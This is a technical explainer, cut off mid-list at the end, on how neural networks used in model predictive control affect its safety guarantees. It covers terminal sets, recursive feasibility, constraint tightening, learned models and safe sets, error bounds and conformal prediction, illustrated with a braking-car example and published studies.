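# Neural networks in model predictive control: safety guarantees, verification and human supervision

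## What is model predictive control, and what do its safety guarantees rest on?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which the controller uses a mathematical model to plan a short way into the future, carries out only the first move of the plan, and then plans again from the system's new state. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s, and engineers have since applied it to walking robots, drones and miniature racing cars. Much of its appeal is that an engineer can write limits, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance, directly into the planning problem and, under certain conditions, prove that the controller will always respect them.

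Some model predictive controllers now use a neural network as the model, while others use one to replace the optimiser or work alongside it. How much of the safety proof still holds depends on its assumptions.

### The feedback loop and the planning problem

Control engineers call the physical system they control, such as a reactor, a car or an aircraft, the plant. Its state, x, is the set of numbers needed to predict what the plant will do next under given inputs. For a car driving towards a wall, its speed and its distance to the wall are enough. The input, u, is what the controller can set, which in this example is the braking. Sensors measure the plant, usually incompletely and with some noise, and an estimator infers the state from their readings. The controller uses this estimate to choose an input, the plant responds, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats. A policy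 is any rule that maps a state to an input, such as a thermostat, an MPC controller or a neural network that outputs steering commands.

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, breaks the MPC cycle into four steps:

1. Estimate the current state, and update the target and the description of the surroundings.
2. Starting from that estimate, find the best sequence of inputs for the next N time steps.
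3. Apply the first input of the sequence for one time step.
4. Measure again, shift the planning window forward by one step, and repeat.

The controller never applies the rest of the sequence to the plant, though the solver may reuse it as a first guess. By the next step the controller has a new measurement, and a plan that uses it is usually better than the old one.

Step 2 is an optimisation problem. Let i count the steps ahead, and call N the horizon. The optimiser looks for inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

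ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to these conditions:

- x(0) is the current state;
- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) at every step, where f is the prediction model;
- x(i) lies in X and u(i) lies in U at every step, where X and U hold the permitted states and inputs;
- x(N) lies in T, the terminal set.

The stage cost ℓ expresses what the engineer wants, typically as a weighted sum of the squared distance from a target and the squared control effort. The terminal cost F accounts for what happens after the horizon. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly and reliably. A nonlinear model usually makes the problem non-convex, and the solver then often returns a plan that is only locally optimal.

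MPC computes inputs by solving an optimisation problem, and this defines a policy, which is a function from the state to the input. The standard textbook, *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017), gives an example small enough to write this function out. The state is a single number, the model is x⁺ = x + u (where x⁺ is the next state), the input u must stay between −1 and 1, and the horizon is two steps. From x = 10, the optimiser plans an input of −1 at both steps, which takes the state to 9 and then 8. Solving the problem for every x shows that the input is −3x/5 when x is between −5/3 and 5/3, −1 when x is above that range, and 1 when x is below it. For larger plants nobody can write the function out, but MPC does not need it, because it solves the problem only at the states the plant visits.

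### Why meeting a limit now is not safety

For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The wall is 45 m away, so the car can still stop. An MPC controller now controls the car, planning in one-second steps with a horizon of one step. Its only state constraint is that the distance to the wall must not fall below zero, and its cost function favours maintaining speed.

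The plan that minimises the objective is to coast. After one second the car will be 25 m from the wall, which satisfies the constraint, so the optimiser returns the plan as a valid solution. But the car needs 40 m to stop, and full braking from 25 m would only lower the speed of impact to about 12 m/s. The controller does not brake even then, because coasting for another second, to 5 m, also satisfies the constraint. The solver does not report that no permitted input works until the car is 5 m from the wall. This is a quarter of a second before the crash, and 1.75 seconds after the last moment when braking could have prevented it.

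Every state on the way satisfied the constraint. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, define safety accordingly, over all future times: some states satisfy every limit today and yet lead to a violation that no input can avert. What one needs is a safe set, a set of permitted states from which some permitted input always keeps the plant inside the set. The technical name is a control-invariant set. For the car it is

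S = all pairs of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/10.

Full braking keeps the car in S. While the car brakes at 5 m/s², its distance to the wall and its stopping distance v²/10 both shrink at the rate v, so the margin between them stays constant. Outside S, the car will hit the wall whatever the controller does. Lee gives the example of a cart that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.25 m to stop but has only 0.15 m left, so replanning cannot stop it in time.

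Requiring every plan to end in S prevents this. If the car brakes at a constant rate b for the first second, it will be 25 + b/2 metres from the wall at a speed of 20 − b. The plan then ends in S only if 25 + b/2 ≥ (20 − b)²/10, which means b must be at least about 3.6 m/s². The car therefore has to start braking now, though not yet with full force.

A longer horizon would also have helped. The car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a four-second horizon covers the whole stop, and the distance limit alone is then enough to rule out the trap. The necessary horizon is easy to determine for a car but much harder for a reactor with thirty state variables, and a long horizon makes every optimization problem slower to solve.

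Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, shows the failure in simulation. The plant is a point mass whose position and speed must both stay within ±10. It starts at position 7.3, moving towards the position limit at speed 10. With a horizon of five short steps and no terminal set, the first five problems have solutions. Then the last predicted state touches the edge of the permitted region, the next problem has no solution, and the solver stops with an error. When Fink repeats the run with a terminal set, the controller brakes at full force from the start and brings the mass to its target.

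### Recursive feasibility

The car's controller lacked recursive feasibility, the property that if the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step. The proof of recursive feasibility is short when the planning problem includes a terminal set.

Suppose the optimiser has found a plan u(0), …, u(N−1) that starts from the current state, stays within every limit and ends at a state x(N) in T. The controller applies u(0) and, if the model is exact, the plant reaches the predicted state x(1). From there, the remaining inputs u(1), …, u(N−1) still lead to x(N) without breaking a limit, but they are one input short of the new horizon. Because T is a safe set, some permitted input at x(N) keeps the state in T. Appending that input gives a full-length plan that meets every condition, so the new problem has at least one solution. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

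The proof requires only that this shifted plan exists; the optimiser may find a better one. In the car example, the appended input is full braking. If the solver fails at some step, the controller can also fall back on the remainder of the last good plan, provided that the plant is in the state the plan predicted.

The smallest possible terminal set T is the resting point itself, where the plant can stay once it arrives. Fink points out that a small T shrinks the set of states from which the controller can start, because every plan must reach T within N steps. For linear plants, software can compute a large T by working backwards from the target. It adds every state that some permitted input takes to the target in one step, then repeats this with the enlarged set until it finds no new states. No such routine exists for nonlinear plants in general, so engineers often settle for a small region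 around the target where a simple linear controller can be shown to work.

That difficulty has led some researchers to drop the terminal set. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) add a further stretch to the end of the plan and multiply its costs by λ. Let Ω be a region around the target, bounded by a cost level β, in which ordinary MPC already steers the plant to the target. They prove that if the main part of an optimal plan does not end in Ω, the plan never passes through Ω. Each of the N steps in the main part then costs at least d, and the added stretch costs more than λβ. So if the optimal cost is at most Nd + λβ, the main part must end in Ω, even though no constraint requires it. Raising λ enlarges the region of starting states that the proof covers. The proof still assumes a safe region, so someone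 has to show that Ω exists and determine how far it extends.

### Stability, and limits that may bend

Recursive feasibility does not guarantee that the controller reaches its target. A car that stops 45 m short of the wall and never moves again satisfies all its constraints forever, even if its destination is 5 m from the wall. Stability means that a plant that starts near the target stays near it and, in the stronger version, converges to it. A stable controller can still be unsafe. If it overshoots the target by 10 m before settling, the car will hit a wall 5 m beyond the target.

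Lee gives a simple example of MPC that is always feasible and never stable. The plant is x⁺ = ax + u with a greater than 1, so its state moves away from zero when no input is applied. There are no limits, the horizon is one step, and the cost is qx²/2 + ru²/2. The input cannot change the present state x, and the cost does not include the next state, so the optimal input is zero at every step and the state grows without bound. Adding a terminal cost s(x⁺)²/2 on the next state makes the plant stable, but only if s exceeds r(a − 1). For general plants, the corresponding condition is that inside T some simple controller lowers the terminal cost at each step by at least the stage cost it incurs. The cost of the shifted plan is then at most that of the old plan minus the stage cost just incurred. The new optimal plan has a cost no higher than the shifted plan's, so the optimal cost falls step by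 step until the plant reaches the target.

In practice, engineers also soften some of the constraints. A hard constraint g(x, u) ≤ 0 must always hold. Its soft version is g(x, u) ≤ ε, where ε ≥ 0 is a slack variable that the optimiser chooses. The slack adds a penalty to the cost, usually one term proportional to ε and one proportional to ε². Soft constraints keep the solver from failing when, for example, a temperature has drifted slightly above its target band. Schoellig and colleagues note that for convex problems a large enough proportional penalty is exact, meaning that the soft problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution, so violations occur only when they are unavoidable.

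This makes soft constraints attractive, but a successful solve no longer means that the plan satisfies them. If the wall constraint in the car example is softened, the solver returns a plan even from 5 m, where the hard constraint left it without a solution. That plan runs into the wall and incurs the penalty. Lee advises keeping physical limits on motors and brakes hard, and warns that softening a collision constraint changes what a feasible solution means. Anyone supervising such a controller has to check the slack values, because the absence of an error message is little evidence that the plan is safe.

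### Disturbances and constraint tightening

So far we have assumed that the plant does exactly what the model predicts, which no real plant does. The usual way to account for the difference is to write x⁺ = f(x, u) + w, where w combines model errors and outside disturbances such as wind, and to assume that w always stays within a known bounded set. The proof of recursive feasibility then fails at one step, the claim that the plant arrives at x(1). The plant arrives only near x(1), and if the old plan ran right along a limit, the plant may end up beyond it.

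Constraint tightening handles disturbances by planning against limits that are stricter than the real ones and become stricter with each step ahead. Suppose one step's disturbance can push a position off by up to half a metre, and that errors neither grow nor fade. The planner then keeps half a metre from the limit one step ahead, a metre two steps ahead, and so on. After one step, the plant may be up to half a metre off the plan. The point that was two steps ahead, with a metre to spare, is now one step ahead and still has at least the half metre that the new problem requires. The shifted plan therefore satisfies the tightened limits, and recursive feasibility holds again, provided the terminal set is also safe under every disturbance in the assumed set.

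If nothing corrected the error, the margins would soon take up all the room within the limits. Tube-based methods therefore add a simple feedback law that pulls the plant back towards the planned path, so that the error stays within a tube of fixed width. Under a persistent disturbance, the plant converges only to a neighbourhood of the target, whose size depends on the size of w. Where a worst-case bound would be far too cautious, stochastic MPC instead requires each limit to hold with a given probability, such as 99%. This allows violations by design, and a 99% probability at each step can mean a much lower probability of staying within the limits for a whole day.

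### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem, then, has the form of an "if". Four premises carry it:

- The model's error stays within the assumed bound. The proof covers no disturbance larger than the bound, and in the car example a wet road that weakens the brakes would be enough.
- The controller knows the state, or knows it up to an error that the margins allow for. Lee mentions the case of an underestimated speed, which makes the computed stopping distance too short.
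- The solver finishes in time. Estimation, optimisation and communication together have to fit within one time step with something to spare, and the slowest solve matters more than the average one. A car at 20 m/s covers two metres in a tenth of a second, so a late answer belongs to a state that the car has already left.
- The terminal set really is a safe set, for the true nonlinear plant as well as for the linear approximation with which the engineer designed it.

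The planning problem covers only the time steps themselves, so clearance between them needs a separate check. The controller also needs a rule for what to do when a premise fails. Repeating the last command is a common response, but it would be the worst choice for the coasting car, and Lee points out that it does not preserve feasibility in general.

None of these premises depends on where the model or the policy came from. A model fitted to data can satisfy the first premise if someone can establish the bound.

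### The layers around the controller

In a process plant, many small feedback loops each hold one flow, pressure or temperature at a set value. The MPC controller usually runs on a supervisory computer above these loops and periodically adjusts their set values, taking the whole plant into account. It rarely controls a valve directly. If it performs badly, an operator can switch it off, and the loops continue with the last set values or with values the operator enters.

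Alarms sit above normal control and prompt the operator to act. The last layer is the safety layer, made up of trips and interlocks. Trips shut equipment down once a measurement passes a set point, and interlocks block dangerous commands. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major accident hazards, requires this layer to be sufficiently independent of the control system. If the two share sensors, power supplies, wiring routes or maintenance staff, the operating company must show how it has dealt with failures that would affect both at once.

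The guidance also gives figures for how often each layer fails. The failure rate claimed for an ordinary control system may be no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or roughly one failure in eleven years. An operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, though exceptional care with alarms and training may reduce that to one in a hundred. For the best protective systems, the claimed rate may be as low as 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. If the layers fail independently, these figures can be multiplied. For example, if a dangerous control failure occurs every eleven years and the operator misses one in ten, about one unhandled event per century is left for the trips to catch. This calculation is not valid if the layers share a sensor.

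The MPC controller in a refinery therefore normally carries no safety claim. Its constraints keep the plant productive and away from the trip points, where a separate system shuts it down to protect people. A neural network that makes the controller plan badly costs money and triggers the protection layers above it more often. Cars and drones can't rely on shutdown in the same way. Cutting the power makes many reactors safe, but not a drone in flight, so the mathematical guarantee has to provide protection that a separate shutdown system provides elsewhere.

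### Neural networks and the Lipschitz constant

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. In the basic feedforward form, a list of input values z passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix W and adds a vector b, and every layer but the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and vectors to bring the outputs close to the desired ones on a set of examples, usually by reducing the mean squared error. With enough layers and entries, a network can approximate almost any continuous relationship, including the motion of a plant or the inputs an MPC optimiser would choose. The proofs above require a bound on the error in every state the plant may reach, which the training error does not provide because it covers only the examples.

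A network's Lipschitz constant is a number L such that the outputs for any two inputs z and z′ differ by at most L times the distance between z and z′. If a network turns measured distance into a braking command with L = 2 (in m/s² per metre), a measurement error of half a metre can change the command by at most 1 m/s². The constant also helps bound the network's error between test points. If the error at a tested state is at most e, and the function the network approximates has Lipschitz constant K, then the error at a distance r from that state is at most e + (L + K)r. A fine enough grid of tests can therefore bound the error over a whole region, although the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

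Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard. For common nonlinear functions, Schoellig and colleagues give the standard upper bound, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer's matrix can stretch a vector. This bound is valid but often much larger than the true constant. Ten layers that each stretch by at most 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if no single input is stretched fully in every layer. Designers can keep the bound low by rescaling the matrices during training (spectral normalisation), but the network can then no longer follow sharp changes in the behaviour it is meant to learn.

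## Where do neural networks enter the control loop, and what can each one break?

Almost any part of the planning problem can be a neural network. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) lists the cost functions, the constraints, the prediction model and the feedback law among the parts that researchers have fitted to data. Networks can also estimate the state from which each plan starts and provide the solver's initial guess.

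*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to combine MPC with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to lower a cost. It groups them by whether MPC is the expert that a network imitates, a part of the policy, or a way to compute how good a state is. For safety, it matters more whether anything else in the loop would catch a wrong output, so the table orders the network placements by that criterion, from least to most harmful.

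| What the network supplies | Why engineers want it | Premise at risk | What a wrong output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess for the optimiser | Fewer iterations per solve | The solver finishes in time | Slows the solve; a constraint check still rejects bad plans |
| Stage cost or terminal value | Good behaviour with a short horizon | The terminal cost falls fast enough for stability | Poor or unstable control; the limits hold if a valid terminal set remains |
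| Correction to a physical model | Accuracy where the known physics leaves gaps | The model's error stays within its bound | Plans miss by the error in the correction, which the designer can cap |
| Whole prediction model | No usable physical model exists, or it runs too slowly | The model's error stays within its bound | Breaks limits once the error exceeds the margins; comparing predictions with measurements can reveal it |
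| Replacement for the optimiser | Answers within microseconds | Every input comes from a plan that meets the constraints | Can steer the plant out of the safe set, with no solver to report a failure |
| Terminal or safe set | Nobody can compute the exact set for most nonlinear plants | The terminal set really is safe | The solver accepts plans that end in a trap |
| State estimate | Cameras and similar sensors cover what simple ones cannot | The controller knows the state | Every check runs on the wrong state |

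For a learned model or an optimiser replaced by a network, the usual remedy is to treat the network's error as a disturbance and tighten the constraints to match. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), for example, treats an input error of at most ε as a disturbance of at most Lε in the next state, where L is the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to the input. Network errors in the last two rows are worse because they affect the test that would catch other errors.

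### The output changes the next input

Unlike a network that labels photographs, a network in a control loop affects its own next input, because its output changes the plant's state and the new state is fed back to it. Suppose engineers train a braking network on runs of a good controller, which at 20 m/s always starts to brake at least 40 m from the wall. If the network brakes a quarter of a second late, the car is 35 m from the wall and still doing 20 m/s. No training run contains that state, so the network's test error doesn't measure how accurate its output is there, and the next mistake may well be larger.

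Other road users are a second cause of the same effect. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, point out that surrounding vehicles respond to the truck, which shifts the states on which its network was trained. Earlier work had tested learned terminal costs only in settings where nothing reacted to the controlled system.

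### First guesses

The solver's first guess is usually the last plan, shifted by one step. In a 60-step run in *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026), the solver needed a median of 13 iterations from a cold start and 3 when it started from the previous solution. When conditions change suddenly and the old plan is no longer much use, a network can supply the guess instead. *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that a learned guess cuts iterations while preserving feasibility, because the solver still enforces the constraints. A learned guess can also preserve MPC's stability guarantee, according to *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), but the solver still has to run, which may limit the speed-up.

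A poor initial guess mostly lengthens the slowest solves. *Behavior–Realization Separation for Constrained Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) gives timings for 1,500 solves with and without a warm start (not a learned one). In one set-up, removing the warm start raised the average solve time only from 3.45 to 4.24 ms, but roughly doubled the longest from 8.67 to 17.73 ms. Every solve still finished within the 20 ms control period, but the longest would have missed a 15 ms deadline.

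All this assumes that the solver runs until the plan meets the constraints, but many fast controllers don't have time for that. They allow a fixed number of iterations, sometimes just one. A bad first guess can then leave the plan violating constraints instead of just slowing the solver down. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) compares guesses by the constraint violation left after 0, 5 and 10 iterations, and finds that the quality of a guess depends on the accuracy of the learned model behind it. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) runs a single step of Newton's method per control step, so it simulates the planned inputs forward and checks the resulting states against the limits. Without such a check, the first guess does not belong at the top of the table.

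### Learned costs and terminal values

The ideal terminal cost F is the optimal value function V*(x), the lowest total cost obtainable from x onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V*(x) = min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + V*(f(x, u))],

so with F = V* a one-step plan is as good as an endless one. Nobody can compute V* for most plants, but reinforcement learning can train a network to approximate it.

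Suppose the network's estimate F differs from V* by at most e everywhere. Under the best input, V* falls at each step by exactly the stage cost, so F falls by at least the stage cost minus 2e. The stability proof requires F to fall by at least the full stage cost. With this error, F is guaranteed to decrease only where the stage cost exceeds 2e, and closer to the target the plant may drift.

A wrong terminal value cannot make the plant violate its limits as long as every plan must also end in a valid terminal set. If the designer drops that set, the value function has to keep plans away from states where a violation can no longer be avoided. The coasting car with its one-step horizon would have braked if F had put a high enough cost on being 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

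Hamze and colleagues' truck is in that position. It drives on a simulated three-lane highway, where no terminal set can be guaranteed safe because other vehicles may enter the truck's surroundings at any time. The control problem discourages collisions only through large penalties. With a one-step horizon and F = 0, the truck collided in 86 of 100 episodes. With the learned F, it had no collisions.

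Plain MPC also had no collisions once it planned two steps ahead, and it took 4.3 ms per decision, against 29.1 ms for the one-step version with the network. The learned value helped most with driving cost, which averaged 329 per step with a three-step horizon, against 754 for plain MPC with five steps. Costs varied so much between episodes (standard deviations of 1,488 and 2,019) that this gap is less than two standard errors if the episodes are independent. The three-step version with the learned value also took about five times as long per decision, 91.6 ms against 17.5 ms. With five steps and the learned value, one episode in 100 ended in a collision, which is too few to distinguish from none.

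The direction of the error seems to matter more than its size. Hamze and colleagues also estimated F by simulating a simple driving rule for 10 or 20 steps past the horizon, with all other vehicles staying in their lanes. These estimates were too optimistic. For horizons of two to five steps, the 20-step estimate led to collisions in 2–4% of episodes and the 10-step estimate in 0–2%. The network's estimates erred on the pessimistic side, because rare but very large collision penalties had dominated its training, and the truck drove at about 21 m/s instead of 22.6 m/s.

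The stage cost can also be learned. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust both the stage and terminal costs. If the constraints are hard and the terminal set is valid, a badly learned cost makes the controller pursue the wrong goal without violating the constraints. If slack variables soften the constraints, the cost also includes a penalty on slack, and training that lowers this penalty too far allows violations that the controller could have avoided.

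### Learned safe sets

*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) uses a network that takes a robot arm's joint angles and direction of motion and returns the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within its limits. A state counts as safe if its speed is at most (1 − α) times this maximum, where α is a safety margin.

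For the car, the exact function is √(10d), or 15.8 m/s at 25 m. A network that overestimates it by 10% would let a plan end 25 m from the wall at 17.4 m/s, but the car needs 30 m to stop from that speed. The solver would still report success, and any error message would come too late for the car to stop before the wall, as it did for the coasting car.

A learned set can also fail when it is not too large. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, note that a set inside the largest safe set need not be invariant. The arm can stop from every state in the learned set, but its path to a standstill may leave that set. The next planning problem then has no solution, even though the arm is in no danger. They tested 100,000 states near the boundary of a learned set for four joints, and the solver could not satisfy the invariance condition in 0.91% of them. Raising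 α removes overestimates of the safe set but does not make the learned set invariant.

Two MPC designs tolerate gaps of this kind. In receding-constraint MPC, the set constraint applies to one predicted state, r steps ahead, instead of always to the last. After each control step that state is one step closer, so r drops by one. A soft constraint pulls the end of the plan towards the set, and once the end lies inside, r returns to almost the full horizon of N steps. The controller has up to N steps to find a new plan that ends in the set, whereas ordinary MPC must find one at every step. Parallel-constraint MPC solves N problems at once, each with the set constraint at a different step, and uses the solution whose safe state lies furthest ahead.

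The 2023 proof of recursive feasibility for the receding design assumed only that the plant can return to the set within N steps from any state in it, and the number of steps could differ between states. Lunardi and colleagues found in 2026 that this assumption is too weak, because the state that meets the constraint can change from one solve to the next and postpone the return indefinitely. The corrected theorem requires a single number of steps that works for every state in the set. Their learned set fails that condition at 0.69% of the tested states, only slightly less often than it fails ordinary invariance (0.91%). It fails the weaker condition that suffices for the parallel design at only 0.02%.

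Since even 0.02% rules out a proof, all these designs include a safe abort. When r runs out, the controller computes a path to a standstill from the last predicted state inside the set and follows it. This guarantees safety if the model is exact, the learned set is never too large, and the computer finds the path in time.

The measured failures, meaning runs that broke a limit, fell a long way but not to zero:

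- In 2023, with a three-joint arm and 100 simulations per design, MPC without a safe set failed 31 times. A soft terminal constraint made no difference. A hard one with safe abort failed 22 times at α = 2% and 9 times at 10%, and the receding design 5 and 3 times. The abort took up to 80 ms to compute, though, and the simulation assumed that it would fit into a 5 ms step.
- Fontanari and colleagues ran 500 simulations per design. The parallel design's failures fell from 13.4% to 1.8% as α rose from 2% to 15%. The abort itself failed 91% of the time at the small margin and still 37% at the large one.
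- In 2026, with four joints and 400 simulations, the receding design failed in less than 2% of runs once α exceeded 30%. Forcing every plan to end at a standstill never failed, but its tracking cost was always more than 30% above the optimum, against 15–18% for the designs with a learned set. By then the abort nearly always fitted into one step.

The 2026 software does not check the network's constraint after each solve, because strict checking caused many needless aborts. The receding design also ran on a real six-joint arm, which stayed within its limits while a person steered it towards obstacles. The planner was fast enough for hardware, or nearly so, with 92% of cycles meeting the 10 ms period. But joint friction disturbed the feedback so much that the team planned each step from the previous prediction instead of the measured state, so the run did not test the full feedback loop.

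Another approach limits what the network can do. In *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (2025), the network's output is never negative, and the controller subtracts it from the distance to the nearest obstacle. The network can therefore only shrink the set of states that are clear of obstacles. This is a weak guarantee, because a state can be clear of obstacles and still lead to a collision, as with the coasting car.

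### Learned perception

A robot in an unknown building needs a new safe set each time its view changes. Computing the set exactly takes seconds, so *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a network that estimates it from the robot's local observations within milliseconds. Training prioritizes accuracy near the set's boundary, where an estimate with the wrong sign can label an unsafe state as safe. In this design, a single network error can corrupt both the controller's representation of its surroundings and the check that a plan is safe.

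More commonly, a network turns camera images into a distance or a position, which the rest of the controller treats as a measurement. Suppose the network overestimates the distance to a wall by 4 m. The controller has an exact model and the exact safe set S, and starts full braking when the estimate is 40 m. The wall is actually 36 m away, so the car hits it at 6.3 m/s. At impact, the estimated distance is 4 m, just enough to stop from that speed. Throughout, every optimization problem has a solution, every predicted state agrees with the next estimate, and every slack variable stays at zero.

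Constraint tightening can handle such errors if their size can be bounded. With a proven bound of 4 m, the car would start braking 4 m earlier. Hamze and colleagues assume normally distributed errors in the measured position, speed and acceleration of other vehicles. They widen the required gap by a multiple of the resulting uncertainty, which grows with each step ahead. With a two-step horizon and the learned terminal value, adding both the noise and the wider gaps raised the driving cost from 257 to 585, with no collisions in either case. The network had been trained on perfect observations, without the wider gaps.

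Errors in a vision network often persist from frame to frame. Low sun or an unfamiliar wall can push every estimate in the same direction, so later images do not correct earlier ones, and the spread of errors measured in good conditions does not limit how large the error can be. Much of the theory does not address this problem because, as Schoellig and colleagues note, many problems in learning-based control assume that measurements of the state are available. In the car, a distance reading from a source other than the camera network, such as radar, would reveal the 4 m error. An emergency brake that used the same camera estimate would trigger just as late as the controller.

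## Can constraints be guaranteed when the prediction model is learned?

Constraints can be guaranteed with a learned model only if engineers know a bound on the model's error in every state the plant may reach. Control engineers had good methods for using such a bound to make safe plans long before they used neural networks. Getting the bound is the hard part, because every known method requires an assumption about the real plant.

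### Known physics plus a learned part

Engineers rarely ask a network to learn everything about a plant. They write the true dynamics as

f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

where h is the physics they know and g is whatever h leaves out, and they train a network ĝ to approximate g. The planner then predicts with h + ĝ. Drgoňa and colleagues describe a predictor for road traffic in which the network supplies only steering and acceleration, and the equations of motion turn these into a path. No predicted vehicle can then exceed its physical limits. This rules out impossible predictions, but a possible prediction can still be wrong.

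The remaining error, w = g(x, u) − ĝ(x, u), counts as a disturbance, so constraint tightening works as before if w always lies in a known bounded set W.

In the car, h relates distance, speed and deceleration, and the network supplies only the deceleration that full braking produces. Suppose the training data come from dry roads, where full braking gives 6 m/s². According to the model, the car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the planner accepts any plan that starts full braking at least that far from the wall. On a wet road, full braking gives only 5 m/s². The car starts braking at 35 m, with 1.7 m to spare according to the model, and hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 35), or about 7 m/s.

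If the engineers had known that the prediction could be off by 1 m/s², they could have planned for it. Such an error changes the speed by 1 m/s and the position by half a metre after one second, and by 2 m/s and 2 m after two. Tightening the constraints against the worst case amounts to planning with a deceleration of 5 m/s² throughout, so the car starts braking at 40 m and stops in time. It therefore brakes 6.7 m earlier than it otherwise would, even on dry roads. The feedback law of tube-based MPC can't shrink this margin, because the brakes are already fully on. With a looser error bound of 2 m/s², the car would have to start braking at 50 m.

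### Where an error bound can come from

The Lipschitz argument bounds the error at a distance r from a tested state by e + (L + K)r. Suppose the predicted deceleration was off by at most 0.2 m/s² in tests at speeds up to 15 m/s, and L + K is 0.1 m/s² per m/s. At 20 m/s the error is then at most 0.7 m/s². The designer can bound L but has to assume K, which describes how quickly the behaviour of the real brakes changes with speed. The argument also covers only the network's inputs. Wetness isn't one of them, so the network receives the same input on a wet road as on a dry one, and the bound doesn't account for the difference.

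A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a standard deviation σ(z) along with each prediction μ(z), where z stands for the state and input together. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows away from them. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, use a theorem that turns this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every z is at most βσ(z), where

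β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here λ describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the given number of measurements could carry about g. B is an upper limit on the complexity of g, measured relative to the kernel, a function that specifies how similar outputs at neighbouring inputs are expected to be. The designer therefore has to choose both a kernel that suits the unknown function g and a value for B.

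Schoellig and colleagues fitted models to noisy height measurements of wavy terrain, with no data for one stretch. A model built from periodic functions that matched the terrain predicted the missing stretch well, and a Gaussian process with well-tuned settings became more uncertain there. With the wrong functions or settings, the predictions were inaccurate and the stated uncertainty was too small. They also used a Gaussian process inside MPC for a car with a speed limit on this terrain. The car broke the limit when the speed constraint was not tightened. Tightening it by two standard deviations reduced the violations but raised the cost, and adding data from the missing stretch then lowered the cost.

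Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, which is one reason engineers use ensembles of neural networks instead. They train several networks from different random starting values and use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty, but no theorem links this spread to the prediction error. Ten networks trained on the same dry-road data will all predict about 6 m/s², and their agreement is no evidence that the prediction holds on wet roads.

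Statistical learning theory also provides generalisation bounds, which limit a network's average error on new data based on its training error, the number of examples and the network's flexibility. For large networks these bounds are usually too loose to use, and constraint tightening needs a bound on the largest error rather than the average. Testing on fresh data gives a more useful bound. If no error exceeds a given limit in 1,000 independent tests, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of further cases from the same source will exceed it. At ten control steps per second, that could still mean about one such error every half minute.

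### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction has become popular in learning-based control because it works with any model and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. The engineer sets aside K measured transitions that the network did not train on, and computes for each one a score s, the distance between the prediction and the measurement. After sorting the scores, the engineer takes the one in position

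r = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and calls it q. The next prediction will then be off by at most q with probability at least 1 − α. The proof takes one line. If the new score is equally likely to land in any of the K + 1 places in the ranking, the chance that it lands in one of the lowest r is at least r/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, for example, q is the 95th smallest error. For α below 1%, r would be 100, so 99 runs give no finite bound.

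The new score is equally likely to take any rank only if the calibration and operating data are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Suppose the car's engineers calibrate on 99 dry-road stops and find q = 0.3 m/s². They plan with a deceleration of 5.7 m/s² and start braking 35.1 m from the wall. On the wet road, the car again hits the wall at 7 m/s because the calculation, though correct, applies only to dry-road stops.

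Even on an unchanging road, exchangeability is hard to satisfy. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that successive samples along a trajectory depend on each other, and that errors accumulate when a model predicts from its own predictions. According to *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025), the assumption is especially restrictive when engineers have only one recorded time series. The probability is also an average over all situations, so a 95% bound that almost always holds in gentle driving can still fail in most emergency stops if such stops are rare in the data.

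Several repairs exist, and each adds an assumption or weakens the guarantee:
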